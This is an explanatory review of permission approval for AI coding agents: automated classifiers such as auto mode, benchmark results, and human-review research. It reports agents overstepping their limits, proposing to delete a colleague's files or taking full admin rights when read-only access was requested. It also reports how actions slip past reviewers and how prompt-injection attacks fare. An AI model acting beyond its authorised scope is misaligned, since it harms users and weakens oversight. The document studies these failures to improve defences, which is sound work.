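In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, "clean up the PR" can look like permission to overwrite a pull request's history, but it isn't. The user would know at once whether they had meant that. People are often poor at spotting what a command does, but they are well placed to say whether they wanted it, which is what the classifier most often gets wrong.

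### Requests that leave something out

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness independently with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that make the goal clear but not exactly what the agent may touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the out-of-scope actions. More than a third of all actions never reached the classifier, mostly because the agent had edited a file inside the project instead of running a command. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the out-of-scope ones and 31.9% of the permitted ones. These rates are nearly equal, so d′ is about zero.

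In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but it proposes to delete a colleague's.

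| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, so the table doesn't rank the products. The reviewers' results also varied between runs. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs.

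The reviewers had little chance of doing well, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't solve this. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

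Reviewers were much better at telling permitted actions from out-of-scope ones when the request stated the rule. Yang's group added one sentence to each request, for example allowing deletion only of the user's own files for one part of the software in the development area. On the same actions, the reviewers then missed 8% to 26% of out-of-scope actions and blocked only 2% to 3% of permitted ones, which raised d′ from about zero to between 2.5 and 3.5. Codex still approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised, because it judged their impact to be limited. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 attempts.

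Writing the sentence may therefore be a better use of the user's time than approving each deletion. If it takes 20 seconds, that is as long as answering two prompts, and it may remove the danger before any prompt appears. However, the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. Users may forget the rule that matters, and when Yan's participants were invited to set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask me" and then approved too much. It may work better for the agent to ask a specific question, such as "Only your own files?", before it starts.

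### Does a second reader help?

A company could also have two people check each dangerous-looking request. Radiologists have long done this in breast screening. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* examined 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read without knowing each other's decisions. The first reader found 616 cancers. The second found 82 more, an increase of 13%, but also recalled 530 more healthy women. Each additional cancer therefore took about 1,200 extra readings and six or seven false alarms.

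The benefit is harder to see in smaller studies. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports that, among 28,636 women, double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137. The difference in detection rates wasn't statistically significant.

Software can sometimes take the second reader's place. In a British trial described in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, one reader using a program that marked suspicious areas found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.06 for two readers, but recalled more women (3.9% compared with 3.4%). *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* notes that the readers were experienced and that follow-up was incomplete, so the trial is weaker evidence about the cancers that both methods missed.

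A second approver would help most if the two people missed different things. If each independently caught 13.6% of dangers, together they would catch about 25%. But both would miss a danger hidden behind `npm run clean` if that command were all they saw.

Knowing that someone has already checked can also make people less attentive. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people searched circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a reliable robot had inspected them. The robot missed five defects. People working after it found an average of 3.3 of these, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups searched almost all of each board, so a manager watching them would probably have seen no difference in effort.

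How carefully people check seems to depend on how reliable the previous checker is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises earlier studies in which people didn't reduce their effort when they checked after a moderately reliable partner, and sometimes worked harder after a poor one. An approver who reads commands after an excellent automated reviewer may therefore be in the worst position to catch its rare mistakes. A possible remedy from mammography is to hide the reviewer's verdict until the person has decided, but that gives up the time saved by filtering.

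### Anthropic's case for automated review

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be the default because it is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts and lets people get more done. It reports that users at companies that adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though those users may differ in other ways. It also describes actions that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic, including one where an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control. These cases show that auto mode's reviewer can catch serious mistakes, but Anthropic selected them, so they are weak evidence of how many it misses.

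For obviously dangerous commands, the evidence favours Anthropic by a wide margin. Its prompt injection tests add some support. Claude resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode, but automated review reduced successful attacks on OpenAI's Codex from 19% to 6%. This suggests that automated review can protect an agent that would otherwise fall for an attack.

The advantage shrinks when the command doesn't show the danger or the request doesn't state the limit. In Wu and Chen's test of damage hidden inside tools, 62.7% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 71.6% without any approval, although they ran the reviewer on an OpenAI model. Willison asked in August for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. The independent tests since then didn't include people, so they don't contradict Anthropic's comparison with people, but they show that 89% isn't a general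 catch rate.

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes oneself fits a comparison of the time reviews take and the time they save. If a mistake would waste 1,000 hours and one change in 1,000 is dangerous, even a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous changes saves an average of about eight minutes per change. If auto mode has already checked the change, the saving at the testers' rates falls to about 20 seconds, which is still more than the ten seconds spent on review. A person who reads such a change slowly and knows what it is for should do much better. When auto mode launched in March, The Decoder reported that Anthropic still recommended running Claude Code in a sandbox, so Anthropic didn't present auto mode's reviewer as sufficient alone.

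### Can a model replace the user's judgement?

Wang's group argue that a model can't replace the user in checking whether an agent's actions match the user's intent, because requests are imprecise and some decisions depend on facts only the user has. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also mislead the reviewing model. A rule the user writes, by contrast, requires no guess about what they meant. All 21 products the group examined in April 2026 kept people involved in security decisions, and none relied on a model to check the user's intent.

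The last argument, which treated companies' choices in April as evidence for human approval, has become weaker. Anthropic had already released auto mode as a preview in March, and Codex and Qwen Code now offer automated reviewers too. If companies' choices are good evidence, they now count against human approval.

The argument about missing facts has grown stronger, because testing with AmPermBench produced the predicted failures and better models didn't fix them. The argument about attacks remains open. Auto mode sensibly keeps its classifier from seeing the material where attackers usually hide instructions, but Anthropic's tests didn't include attackers who adapted to the classifier's replies.

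Even when an agent must know what its user wants, a click on "yes" can be a poor record of it. Yan's participants often approved the kinds of actions they had said an assistant should never take. Wang's group accepts that current approval is badly designed and proposes asking about unclear points before work starts, while the user is already thinking about the task. Yan's results support that proposal much better than they support approving each command.

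Another idea is to learn from people's past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues studied the data-sharing choices of 205 people and built a model that predicted them with 85.1% accuracy, or 66.9% without a person's earlier choices. Such a model could spare users many routine questions about their preferences. But past responses to permission prompts would be poor training data for detecting danger. Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts, so a model that always predicted "yes" would be 97% accurate without stopping any dangerous actions.

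### Redesigning the work around the approver

Mitchell and colleagues object to leaving people in charge of a task that weakens the skills they need for it. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less prepared when it fails. They also worry that companies will train agents on careless approvals, which would teach the agents to produce work that is easy to approve rather than safe.

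Their paper proposes many remedies but tests none, and other research supports some better than others. Planting errors has improved detection in laboratory searches. Asking a reflective question before each approval may help less, because it resembles the second question that people answered without searching again. Breaks help people who watch for brief signals over long periods, but they may not help approvers as much, because a prompt stays on the screen. Grouping related changes would reduce interruptions, but approvers might not read to the end of a large group. The evidence that people lose skill comes largely from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it is unknown how quickly approvers lose theirs.

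A remedy that makes prompts slower lowers the break-even loss only if it raises the catch rate by a larger factor than it raises the time per prompt. Suppose a redesign doubles the time per prompt to 20 seconds and raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 60%. With one dangerous request in 1,000, the break-even loss falls from 20 hours to about nine. If the catch rate rises only to 20%, the break-even loss increases to 28 hours and the redesign isn't worth the extra time.

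Some proposals concern the approver's job more than the prompt. Mitchell's group want the approver to be someone who doesn't benefit from finishing quickly, and they want employers to stop rewarding output alone. They also suggest measuring how long people spend on reviews and whether they catch planted errors, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may try to score well rather than review carefully. For routine commands, the harm prevented would be far too small to justify a separate approver. A second person with time set aside and regular practice is easier to justify for changes to a live database, especially if the developers usually use auto mode and would otherwise read commands closely only when the database is at risk.
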